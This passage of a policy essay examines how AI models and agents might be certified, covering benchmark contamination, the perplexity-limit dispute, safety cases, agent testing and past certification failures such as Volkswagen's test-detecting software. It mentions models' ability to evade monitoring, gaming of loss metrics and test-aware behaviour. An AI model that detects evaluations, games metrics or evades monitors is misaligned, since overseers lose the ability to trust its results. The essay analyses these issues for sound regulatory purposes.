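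SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems taken from real software projects, had a different flaw. In February 2026 OpenAI said that the benchmark had lost its value, according to the research group Epoch AI's page on it. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Exposure to the problems raises scores and faulty tests lower them, so a score of, say, 80% could overstate or understate a model's programming ability.

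A benchmark can also measure something other than what its name suggests. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that many were meant to measure abstract qualities, such as reasoning or harmlessness, that have no agreed definition. Only 16% of the 445 used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. A certifier can reasonably state that a model solved 400 of 500 specified problems on a certain date. To state that the model is a competent programmer, or harmless, the certifier would need a separate argument that the problems represent the work or the danger in question.

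### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a limit that would not depend on listing dangers or choosing exam questions. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also hoped that developers would agree on common limits.

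A language model reads a text piece by piece and gives a probability to each possible next piece. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the *N* pieces that actually came next, then

$$\text{perplexity} = \left(\frac{1}{p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_N}\right)^{1/N}$$

Suppose a model gave the four words of "The cat sat down" probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/256, and the fourth root of 256 is 4, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model's predictions were as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely words. A perfect predictor would score 1. Developers often report the natural logarithm of the perplexity, called the loss, which is about 1.39 here.

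Pachocki thinks surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction. He expects more transformative ones at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7, which is a perplexity of about 2 if he uses natural logarithms. He says he doesn't know what those abilities will be and that developers may not be testing for them today. He would therefore like developers to agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they won't cross until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to the monitors that currently check a model's written reasoning.

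Perplexity appeals to certifiers because it is a single number that anyone with access to the model can calculate. But comparing it between companies is harder than it looks. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) points out that Anthropic's models split words into more pieces, called tokens, than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models each give a word a probability of 1/16. A model that treats the word as one token has a perplexity of 16, while a model that splits it into two tokens with a probability of 1/4 each has a perplexity of only 4, although both predict the word equally well. Anthropic's models would therefore seem closer to the limit than they are.

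A fairly simple solution to that problem is to measure the models on the same text and divide by the number of characters instead of tokens. Somebody independent would have to keep the text secret, or developers could train on it.

A harder problem is that perplexity reflects only pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for things like solving problems and writing working code. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity, although GPT-5.2 was released almost three years later and was far more capable.

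Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic in December. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, summarises them:

- **It misses later training.** GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, yet scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit would have stopped the weaker model first.
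- **Developers can game it.** They could adjust training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as strong, at almost no cost.
- **It could push developers towards reinforcement learning.** Kaplan thinks reinforcement learning carries a greater risk of behaviour that people didn't intend. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training exercises contributed to some recent incidents.

Besides loss, Kaplan would track the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

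The o3 example seems decisive against using perplexity as the only limit, but Pachocki had already said that the limits should use other measurements too, so the two companies disagree less than the word "dispute" suggests. Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, called perplexity a natural metric to track and set limits on.

A more basic problem with using perplexity for certification is that good prediction doesn't in itself harm anyone, so a limit on perplexity has a measure and a threshold but no objective. A low score could be a good reason to examine a model more closely, but a score above the limit can't show that a model is safe. Ability to evade monitoring is much closer to what people worry about, but measuring it brings back all the difficulties of choosing tests and wordings.

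### Safety cases

A developer could also write out the whole argument for why its model is safe enough and ask an assessor to find the holes in it. In a safety case, claims state what must be true, evidence bears on those claims, and an argument explains why the evidence supports them. For biological weapons, a short version might look like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model gives novices no significant help in making a biological weapon |
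| Evidence | In a trial with 960 novices in each group, those with the model did no better |
| Argument | The simulated steps are as hard as the real ones, the novices tried as hard as an attacker would, and the company will release the version it tested |

This approach lets the developer choose the objective and evidence that suit its model, and lets an assessor challenge each assumption separately. For example, an assessor who doubts that the novices tried hard enough can challenge that assumption directly. Pachocki also wants developers to agree on how to attack one another's safety cases by the time the next generation of models comes into use.

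The main objection is that a case can be persuasive even when the model is unsafe. The developer writes the case and knows far more about the model than the assessor does. Wiener Stadtwerke's 150-page case for its mail sorter satisfied five experts even though the sorter didn't have to reach any set level of accuracy. A regulator could reduce this problem by setting some of the claims and thresholds itself and leaving the developer to argue that it has met them.

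### What agents do to the argument

Safety cases are harder to write for AI agents, which combine a model with memory, tools and a program that lets it take a series of steps. In June 2026 the US Department of War launched Agent Network, whose agents will continuously scan military intelligence and present options to commanders. The department promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight".

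Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, examined whether current methods could support such a promise. They reviewed 240 documented testing practices and identified eight assumptions behind them. Agents weaken all eight. Seven of them concern the system itself, and fall into three groups (the examples here are illustrative):

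| What testers assume | Why agents weaken the assumption | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Bounded behaviour:** a sample of tests can represent everything the system may do | The agent chooses its own sources and tools while it works | An agent tested on satellite pictures starts to rely on social media posts |
| **Stability:** the system in use is the system that was tested | Memory builds up, results vary between runs, and goals can shift under pressure | After a month of reports about one road, the agent stops checking the others |
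| **Separable parts:** parts that work alone will also work together | Agents affect one another, and faults are hard to trace | One agent sends a convoy over a bridge that another has closed for repairs |

The remaining assumption is that people can supervise the system. Richard and colleagues warn that an operator's presence doesn't guarantee oversight, partly because people have less time to step in when agents delegate to one another. They did not assess how to test supervision, which would require experiments with human operators.

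Long chains of steps make the first two problems worse. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and errors are independent, it completes 50 steps without an error only about 61% of the time. But the errors won't be independent, because each result becomes the input to the next step. An early mistake about which road is open can spoil everything that follows, or a later check may catch it. A tester therefore can't calculate the reliability of the whole task from the reliability of each step.

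Richard and colleagues conclude that the weak point is the argument, not the evidence. The Department of War could run every test it promised and record the results accurately, and still have little reason to think that the agents will behave the same way in the field. They don't conclude that testing is useless. The documented practices can't support a broad claim that an agent system works, but narrower claims may be possible once the methods for them mature. For an agent that suggests supply routes, these might be:

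- It works only on road transport in one province.
- Testers judge the whole sequence of searches and decisions, and not just the final route.
- Separate software blocks any attempt to issue an order.
- When testers repeat a task 100 times, the routes differ by no more than a stated amount.

The block on issuing orders is probably the strongest of these, because it can be ordinary code, which engineers can test thoroughly or even prove correct. Limiting the agent to one province means certifying an application again. This suggests that the way to certify an agent is often to make it less general.

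Some evidence will be available only once the system is in use. Richard and colleagues propose giving each piece of evidence an expiry condition and making a named party responsible for the remaining uncertainty. Their proposal resembles dynamic certification, except that an agent's memory can make the evidence out of date even if nobody updates the agent or moves it to a new setting.

### Ball's plan for private certifiers

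If models and agents change too quickly for a certificate to stay current, the certifier could examine the company that builds them. Ball's plan for doing this starts from his doubt that judges and juries have the expertise to decide what careful AI development looks like. They might have to decide this in the United States, where someone who loses money to a fraudster using a chatbot may be able to sue the chatbot's developer for negligence. Ball also points out that telephone companies don't pay when customers commit fraud by phone.

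His alternative works as follows:

1. A government commission licenses several private certifiers that have technical and legal expertise and are independent of the AI industry.
2. Each certifier publishes safety and security standards. Developers can choose whether to seek a certificate, and the certifier audits those that do once a year.
3. A certified developer gets protection from tort lawsuits (claims for injury or damage) over harm that other people cause by misusing its models.
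4. The developer loses this protection if it is reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the certifier withdraws it because the developer broke the standards.
5. The commission reviews the certifiers regularly, and can revoke the licence of one that acts negligently, for example by ignoring violations.

Like Scherer's proposal, this one offers protection from lawsuits in return for certification, but the certifiers are private and compete with one another. The protection is also narrower in one respect, because it covers only misuse by others. If a model escaped from a company's own test and began to defraud people, the company would still be liable.

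Competition among certifiers could lead developers to choose the most lenient one. To prevent this, Ball proposes that when a certifier loses its licence, every developer it certified loses its protection. If companies A and B use the same lax certifier, and it loses its licence after B's model causes a disaster, A can face lawsuits too. A therefore has a reason to choose a stricter certifier.

Revoking a certifier's licence could work if there are many certifiers. But if one of them covers most of the large developers, the commission may hesitate to revoke its licence, because careful companies would suffer along with careless ones. A smaller penalty would be easier to use, such as a deposit that each certifier forfeits if it ignores violations.

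The protection disadvantages victims of misuse. They can still sue the person who misused the model, but that person may be anonymous or have no money. Ball replies in part that the present system serves victims badly, since only about half of the compensation in tort cases reaches them. He also suggests a weaker version in which full protection ends above a certain level of harm, such as $500 million in property damage.

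The plan leaves the safety standards to the certifiers, so it doesn't supply the missing objective. However, Ball suggests that lawmakers could later judge certifiers by results, such as how often models from the developers they cover cause injury or damage. That would be a real performance goal, and it could work for fairly common harms like fraud. But for a catastrophe that might happen once in 50 years, an ineffective certifier could have a perfect record for a decade.

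### Compliance and adequacy

ARI objects to starting with private certifiers, which many people now call independent verification organisations (IVOs), because "no healthy IVO market exists today". Under ARI's plan, government examiners would do all the work at first. Later, each developer would also choose an accredited private verifier, and eventually the government might assign a second private verifier in place of most of its own examinations.

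ARI also distinguishes between compliance, which an auditor checks by asking whether a developer follows its own published safety framework, and adequacy, which depends on whether that framework meets the government's minimum standards. A company that promises very little can easily comply. ARI would let private verifiers check compliance but would always have the government judge adequacy itself. This seems right, and the same distinction applies to most certificates for organisations, including ISO/IEC 42001. The government would also have to write the minimum standards, and nobody yet knows how to do that well for many of the five dangers.

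Legislators have so far done more about compliance. A 2025 California bill, SB 813, would have set up a scheme similar to Ball's, but it stalled in committee. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both enacted that year, require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. ARI counts three states with such laws and says that none of the laws guarantees an adequate framework. ARI also says that the Trump administration regularly blocks the release of advanced models based on unspecified criteria. If so, the United States has a form of approval before sale without a stated objective, so developers can't know in advance whether their models will pass.

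The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, combines limits on models' abilities with rules for developers. Companies can use it to show they comply with the AI Act's rules on such models. A company whose model poses what the Act calls systemic risk must define levels of risk, mostly by what the model can do, and decide which levels are acceptable. It must then test the model and report the results to the EU's AI Office. Outside evaluators usually take part.

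The code specifies in detail who is responsible for what. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from the European Commission's digital department, explains that a company must assign four jobs: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The company must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. The report's detailed checklist makes compliance easier to audit, but a company could complete it and still set a lenient limit on how much its model may help an attacker. As with the accuracy of a hiring tool, the AI Office could object but would have no published figure to cite.

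### What outside evaluators can see

Private auditing of AI developers is still at an early stage. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a non-profit founded by the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage, launched in January 2026 to promote it. METR has gone further and assessed a developer from the inside. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

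Anthropic gave METR a lot of access but could redact any non-public information. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR was still free to publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose the redactions and describe roughly what was missing. METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust its judgement on points where another expert might disagree.

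This is a serious problem for certificates based on safety cases or company audits. Much of the evidence about an AI developer is a trade secret, whereas a car's test results reveal little about how its detector works. Showing the evidence confidentially to a second evaluator, or to a government, would be a reasonable compromise. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes plans to place evaluators from several organisations inside the company and give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams.

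Companies that invite outside evaluators can also withdraw the invitation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the law require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies that build the most advanced models. Under his proposal, the government could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Mandatory testing would remove a weakness of Ball's plan, under which a developer unconcerned about lawsuits can decline to take part. But the government would still need a way to decide which test results justify blocking a model.

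Hadfield proposes that a government could have developers register their most advanced models before it knows the answer. Developers would confidentially disclose the models' size, their training data, the tests they had run, and any dangers they knew of. They wouldn't have to meet a standard, so registration isn't certification. Commercial buyers would have to check that a model was registered, so the government could quickly halt its use by suspending the registration. If one developer reported that its model could help novices make a weapon, officials could ask every other developer to run the same test, then use the comparable results to set a limit.

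## Do certificates predict safety in practice?

Very few AI systems have been certified long enough to show whether certified systems do less harm than others. Certification has a longer record for cars, websites, breast implants and aircraft. Much of that record is good, but the failures are worth studying because AI certificates could fail in the same ways.

### How Volkswagen passed the emissions test

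In an American emissions test, a car stands on rollers in a laboratory and runs through a fixed schedule of speeds while instruments sample its exhaust. The limit on nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, is a proper performance goal. Volkswagen's diesel cars met that limit in this test from the 2009 model year.

Volkswagen's cars passed emissions tests because their software detected when a test was under way. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA's) notice to the company, the software used signals such as speed, air pressure, engine running time and the position of the steering wheel, which can stay still when a car is driven on rollers. The software turned the emissions controls fully on during a test and made them less effective the rest of the time. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* reports that about 590,000 of the vehicles, including Audis and Porsches,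 were sold in the United States, and that emissions reached up to 40 times the limit.

More laboratory tests of the same kind would not have revealed this. According to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*, researchers at West Virginia University raised concerns in 2014 after measuring emissions from cars in use. Regulators demanded an explanation, and Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 that the cars had a second calibration meant only for certification tests.

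The EPA had already encountered this trick with heavy truck engines. In the 1990s, manufacturers programmed the engines to pass the official test and then pollute more on the open road, according to Coglianese and Nash in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*. The engines released over a million extra tons of nitrogen oxides, which may have contributed to more than 4,100 early deaths.

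Coglianese draws a general lesson in The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*. A performance-based rule can "only be as good as a regulator's ability to monitor outcomes". He later listed four pitfalls of such rules in The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (2017):

- **Conflict:** companies and campaigners still go to court over the limits.
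- **Fraud and gaming:** Volkswagen is his example.
- **Teaching to the test:** a firm satisfies the letter of the rule in the way that suits it best, which may do little for the rule's purpose.
- **Tunnel vision:** the rule covers one goal and firms sacrifice another. American air bags first had to protect a dummy the size of an average man, and some of them killed children and smaller adults.

He doesn't conclude that regulators should give up on performance rules, and the Volkswagen case gives them a reason not to. The road measurements exposed a fraud only because there was a published limit to compare them with. If the law had merely required careful management of emissions, Volkswagen could have argued for years about what "careful" meant.

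Volkswagen's engineers wrote illegal software that reduced a car's emissions when it detected a test. The maker of an emergency braking system could get a similar result without deception by adding thousands of pictures of the standard test dummy to the detector's training data. The car would then perform better on the test track than around real people. AI benchmarks lose their value in a similar way when their questions appear in models' training data.

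### TRUSTe's privacy seals

TRUSTe, an American certifier, sold seals that websites could display next to their sign-up forms. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) examined about half a million popular websites to test whether those with the seal were more trustworthy. Edelman's data came from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested sites automatically, and he disclosed that he was on its advisory board. SiteAdvisor entered a different email address in each sign-up form and counted the messages that arrived. It also installed the programs that sites offered and checked for spyware. Signing up at one site with a TRUSTe seal led to 485 emails a week.

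| | TRUSTe seal | No TRUSTe seal | BBBOnLine seal (a stricter rival) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites | 924 | 528,457 | 287 |
| Untrustworthy | 50 (5.4%) | 13,148 (2.5%) | 3 (1.0%) |

A seal is good news about a site only if trustworthy sites are more likely to hold one:

$$P(\text{seal} \mid \text{trustworthy}) > P(\text{seal} \mid \text{untrustworthy})$$

For TRUSTe, the left side was 0.17% and the right side was 0.38%, so a visitor who saw the seal should have trusted the site slightly less. Sites with something to hide had more use for the seal, and TRUSTe relied largely on what applicants told it about themselves. The seal itself presumably didn't make any site worse. The gap shrank but didn't disappear when Edelman compared only sites that had sign-up forms or downloads.

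TRUSTe had little reason to be strict, because its income came from the sites it certified, which paid up to $7,999 a year. It had reportedly revoked two certifications in ten years. Between January 2003 and the time of the study, it received 3,416 complaints but did not require any member to make a change in response.

TRUSTe (2006) replied that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful one had to change something first. Both claims could be true without changing Edelman's figures. A better defence is that the seal covered privacy policies and TRUSTe had no rule about how much email a site could send. But visitors probably took the seal as a sign of general good behaviour, and TRUSTe advertised that it built confidence. The FTC, the American consumer-protection agency, later approved a settlement over its complaint that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 promised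 annual rechecks between 2006 and 2013 (FTC, 2015).

BBBOnLine demanded more of its applicants. Its sites look better in the table, but only three of the 287 were bad, which is too few to rule out luck. The stricter seal attracted so few customers that BBBOnLine stopped accepting new ones. A car maker choosing an AI certifier would also be tempted to pick the less demanding one.

### PIP and the implants that nobody tested

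From 2001 to 2010 the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made breast implants, many of them filled with cheap industrial silicone. Crown Office Chambers' *Success for women affected by PIP implants in recent French Court ruling* gives estimates of up to 400,000 recipients in as many as 65 countries, and reports that PIP's implants ruptured more often than other implants. PIP's implants had the CE marking because TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier, had approved the company's quality system.

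TÜV Rheinland said its task was to inspect the manufacturing process, not the implants, according to Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015). PIP's founder admitted that staff hid the industrial gel before the inspectors arrived, which was easy because the inspectors announced their visits.

In 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that, under the law at the time, medical device certifiers had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or read a maker's business records. They did have to act if they had evidence that a device might not comply. A certifier could therefore follow the rules for years without testing any implants, and patients could not tell this from the CE marking. A company's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate could mislead people about its AI products in the same way, which is a good reason for the ban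 on putting the ISO/IEC 42001 certification mark on those products.

### The pilots that Boeing assumed

A certificate can also depend on a mistaken assumption about people. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, MCAS, the flight-control function with the faulty requirements, pushed the nose down. Boeing had judged the danger of MCAS activating by mistake acceptable, partly because it assumed that pilots would recognise and correct the problem within about four seconds.

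Boeing tested pilots in a simulator by triggering MCAS alone. When the sensor failed in flight, the control column also shook and the speed readings did not match. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had not simulated that combination. According to a congressional investigation, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a 2012 simulation and called the result catastrophic.

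The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allows employees of a manufacturer to check compliance on its behalf. By November 2016, it had delegated 79 of the Boeing 737 MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing. During development, Boeing changed the plane's MCAS flight-control software so that one activation could move the tail surface by up to 2.5 degrees instead of 0.6. Some FAA engineers who worked on the approval didn't learn of the change.

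Delegation is reasonable because Boeing's engineers know the aircraft best, and the FAA had long relied on it for airliners with excellent records. But the engineers had no special knowledge of how a surprised airline crew would react, so someone outside the company should have tested their assumption about pilots.

### Where certification has worked

Some tests predict safety quite well. IIHS, the American insurers' institute, rates cars by driving a barrier into their sides. In 2011 it studied drivers whose cars had been in real crashes on the driver's side. Drivers of cars rated "good" were 70% less likely to die than drivers of cars rated "poor", after adjustment for the driver's age and sex and the car's type and weight. The reductions for "acceptable" and "marginal" cars were 64% and 49%. Any tendency for careful people to buy safer cars can't explain much of the difference, because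 everyone in the study had already crashed.

Even a flawed standard can save lives. Coglianese's other example of tunnel vision is the American rule on child-resistant packaging. The first containers were so hard to open that some adults left them open. But Gregory Rodgers, of the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, estimated in 1996 that the rule had cut young children's deaths from prescription drugs by about 45%. That estimate depends on a forecast of how many children would have died without the rule, but the forecast would have to be badly wrong for the rule to have had no effect.

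Some evidence also supports management-system certificates. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel studied American workplaces certified to OHSAS 18001, a standard for managing health and safety at work. The workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries than others. Certification then reduced their injuries and illnesses by about 20%, based on a comparison with similar uncertified workplaces.

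Someone choosing an employer can use both results, because the certificate indicates a safer workplace whatever the reason. A legislator who wants to make certification compulsory can count only on the 20%, and perhaps not all of it, since reluctant companies may put in less effort. It is also unclear how far the result applies to AI, because an employer sees its own workers' injuries and often pays for them, whereas the maker of a hiring program may never hear about the good applicants the program overlooked.

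Flight software certified under DO-178 has an even more impressive record, which shows that it is very reliable. It is unclear how much of that reliability is due to certification, because no airliners fly with uncertified software for comparison, and engines, pilot training and accident investigation also improved over the same decades.

### New York's bias audits

The best-studied example within AI is probably New York City's Local Law 144, since medical-device recalls provide little evidence about accuracy. Since July 2023, the law has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor check the tools for bias every year. Employers must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool. The law is stricter in one respect than the EU AI Act, which lets makers of hiring tools assess their own products.

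The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and racial group by dividing the group's selection rate by that of the most selected group. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. A lower ratio would break the four-fifths rule of thumb in American employment guidelines, but the New York law doesn't require any particular ratio. The ratio measures only fairness between groups, so a tool that picked applicants at random would score close to 1.

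In late 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers (*Null Compliance*, 2024). The students looked for the audits as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer.

| | Employers | Published an audit | Published a notice to applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had job openings in New York | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Had none at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

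The other 373 employers may or may not have broken the law. The law applies only if a tool's output is the sole factor in a decision, outweighs every other criterion or overrules a conclusion reached by other means, and employers decide for themselves whether it does. Two companies could use the same software and only one would need an audit. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up email, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because outsiders can't tell whether an employer is ignoring the law or isn't covered by it.

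Nearly all of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were above 0.8, but several auditors said in interviews for a companion study that clients had paid for an audit and then kept it private. An employer that publishes a low ratio gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue for discrimination, while the fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 per violation per day. As with TRUSTe, the public sees a selected group, though here the selection makes the tools look better than they are.

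The published figures can also leave out applicants whose sex or race is missing from the data. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) collected 44 reports covering 116 audits and found that many tools could fall below 0.8 once these applicants were allowed for. Suppose a tool selects 200 of 400 men and 172 of 400 women, a ratio of 0.86, and another 200 applicants didn't state their sex. If those were 100 men and 100 women, and the tool selected 60 of the men and 30 of the women, the true ratio is 0.78.

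The city did little to catch such problems. The New York State Comptroller reviewed its enforcement in a December 2025 report, summarised in DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff examined the same audits and found at least 17 potential cases. They also made test complaints to the city's hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached the responsible department. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, one caller was told to complain to the employer.

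All 32 companies had published an audit, so neither review covered employers that hadn't. The city accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to create a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints, citing limited resources. Applicants can hardly complain about a tool they don't know about, so the city may continue to receive few complaints.

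### Who assesses the assessors?

*Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), published by DSIT, the UK government's science and technology department, counts 524 companies that sell AI assurance, the British term for checking AI systems and vouching for them. It describes the quality of their goods and services as "currently unclear". People can obtain certificates of competence in AI assurance, but none of the organisations that issue them is accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation body.

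DSIT also found that assessors often can't get the information they need, because clients want to protect trade secrets or don't realise how risky their systems are. It considered certifying individual assessors, certifying their methods, and accrediting their firms. It chose to start with individuals because it thought the market was too immature for the other two. The plan did not cover certifying AI products.

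The government has since launched a consortium of professional and industry bodies. BCS, the chartered institute for IT, lists the consortium's tasks as a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and a study of what information assessors need. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* reports that BCS leads the work on the profession, while the National Physical Laboratory and the AI Security Institute work on measurement. DSIT also promised £11 million for new assurance methods.

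These are sensible first steps, but none would yet help someone judge whether a particular audit is reliable. The information study may prove the most useful, because a highly qualified auditor who sees only the client's documents could miss a bad detector as easily as TÜV Rheinland missed the industrial silicone.

### Matching safeguards to failures

Regulators have tried a remedy for most of these failures.

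| What went wrong | Safeguard | Where it exists |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen's cars recognised the test | Vary the test and measure products in ordinary use | The EPA announced screening for cheating software a week after accusing Volkswagen; the EU has required road tests for new car models since 2017 |
| TRUSTe earned money by being lenient | Let somebody other than the applicant choose and pay the certifier | Pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat |
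| TÜV Rheinland inspected a process and not the implants | Visit without warning and test samples | EU medical-device law has required both since its reform after the scandal |
| Boeing misjudged pilots | Test assumptions about users independently, with ordinary users | A US law of December 2020 tightened the FAA's review of such assumptions |
| New York's employers decided whether the law covered them | Keep a public register and look for missing entries | The FDA lists the AI devices it has authorised, though incompletely |

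The Gujarat scheme has the strongest evidence, because Esther Duflo and colleagues tested it in a randomised experiment. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. The researchers randomly selected a group of factories, assigned their auditors by lottery, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a common pool and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accuracy. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment can't show which change mattered most.

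New York could adopt the same arrangement by charging employers a fee and assigning their auditors by lottery. The repeated measurements would be harder to copy, since a second auditor would need the same access to applicants' data. A lottery also works only if most of the auditors are competent, and Britain can't yet confirm that its own are.

Edelman also suggests making certifiers liable for negligent approvals. The PIP case shows how slowly that can work. A French court ordered TÜV Rheinland to pay compensation in 2013, but an appeal court reversed the decision in 2015. In a case brought by 2,700 women, another appeal court ruled against the certifier in 2021 (Cyprus Mail, 2021). Other courts disagreed, and the dispute was back before France's highest civil court in May 2023 (TÜV Rheinland, *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case*, 2023). Liability may still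 make certifiers more careful, but an AI product could be several versions out of date before a court decided whether its certifier had been negligent.

Of these safeguards, the most neglected for the braking system is probably the one Boeing's mistake calls for, an independent test of how people respond when the system fails. If a certificate assumes that drivers will brake in time for nine out of ten pedestrians that the detector misses, the test should measure how often they do. The drivers tested should be ordinary owners who have used the system for months and no longer expect it to fail.
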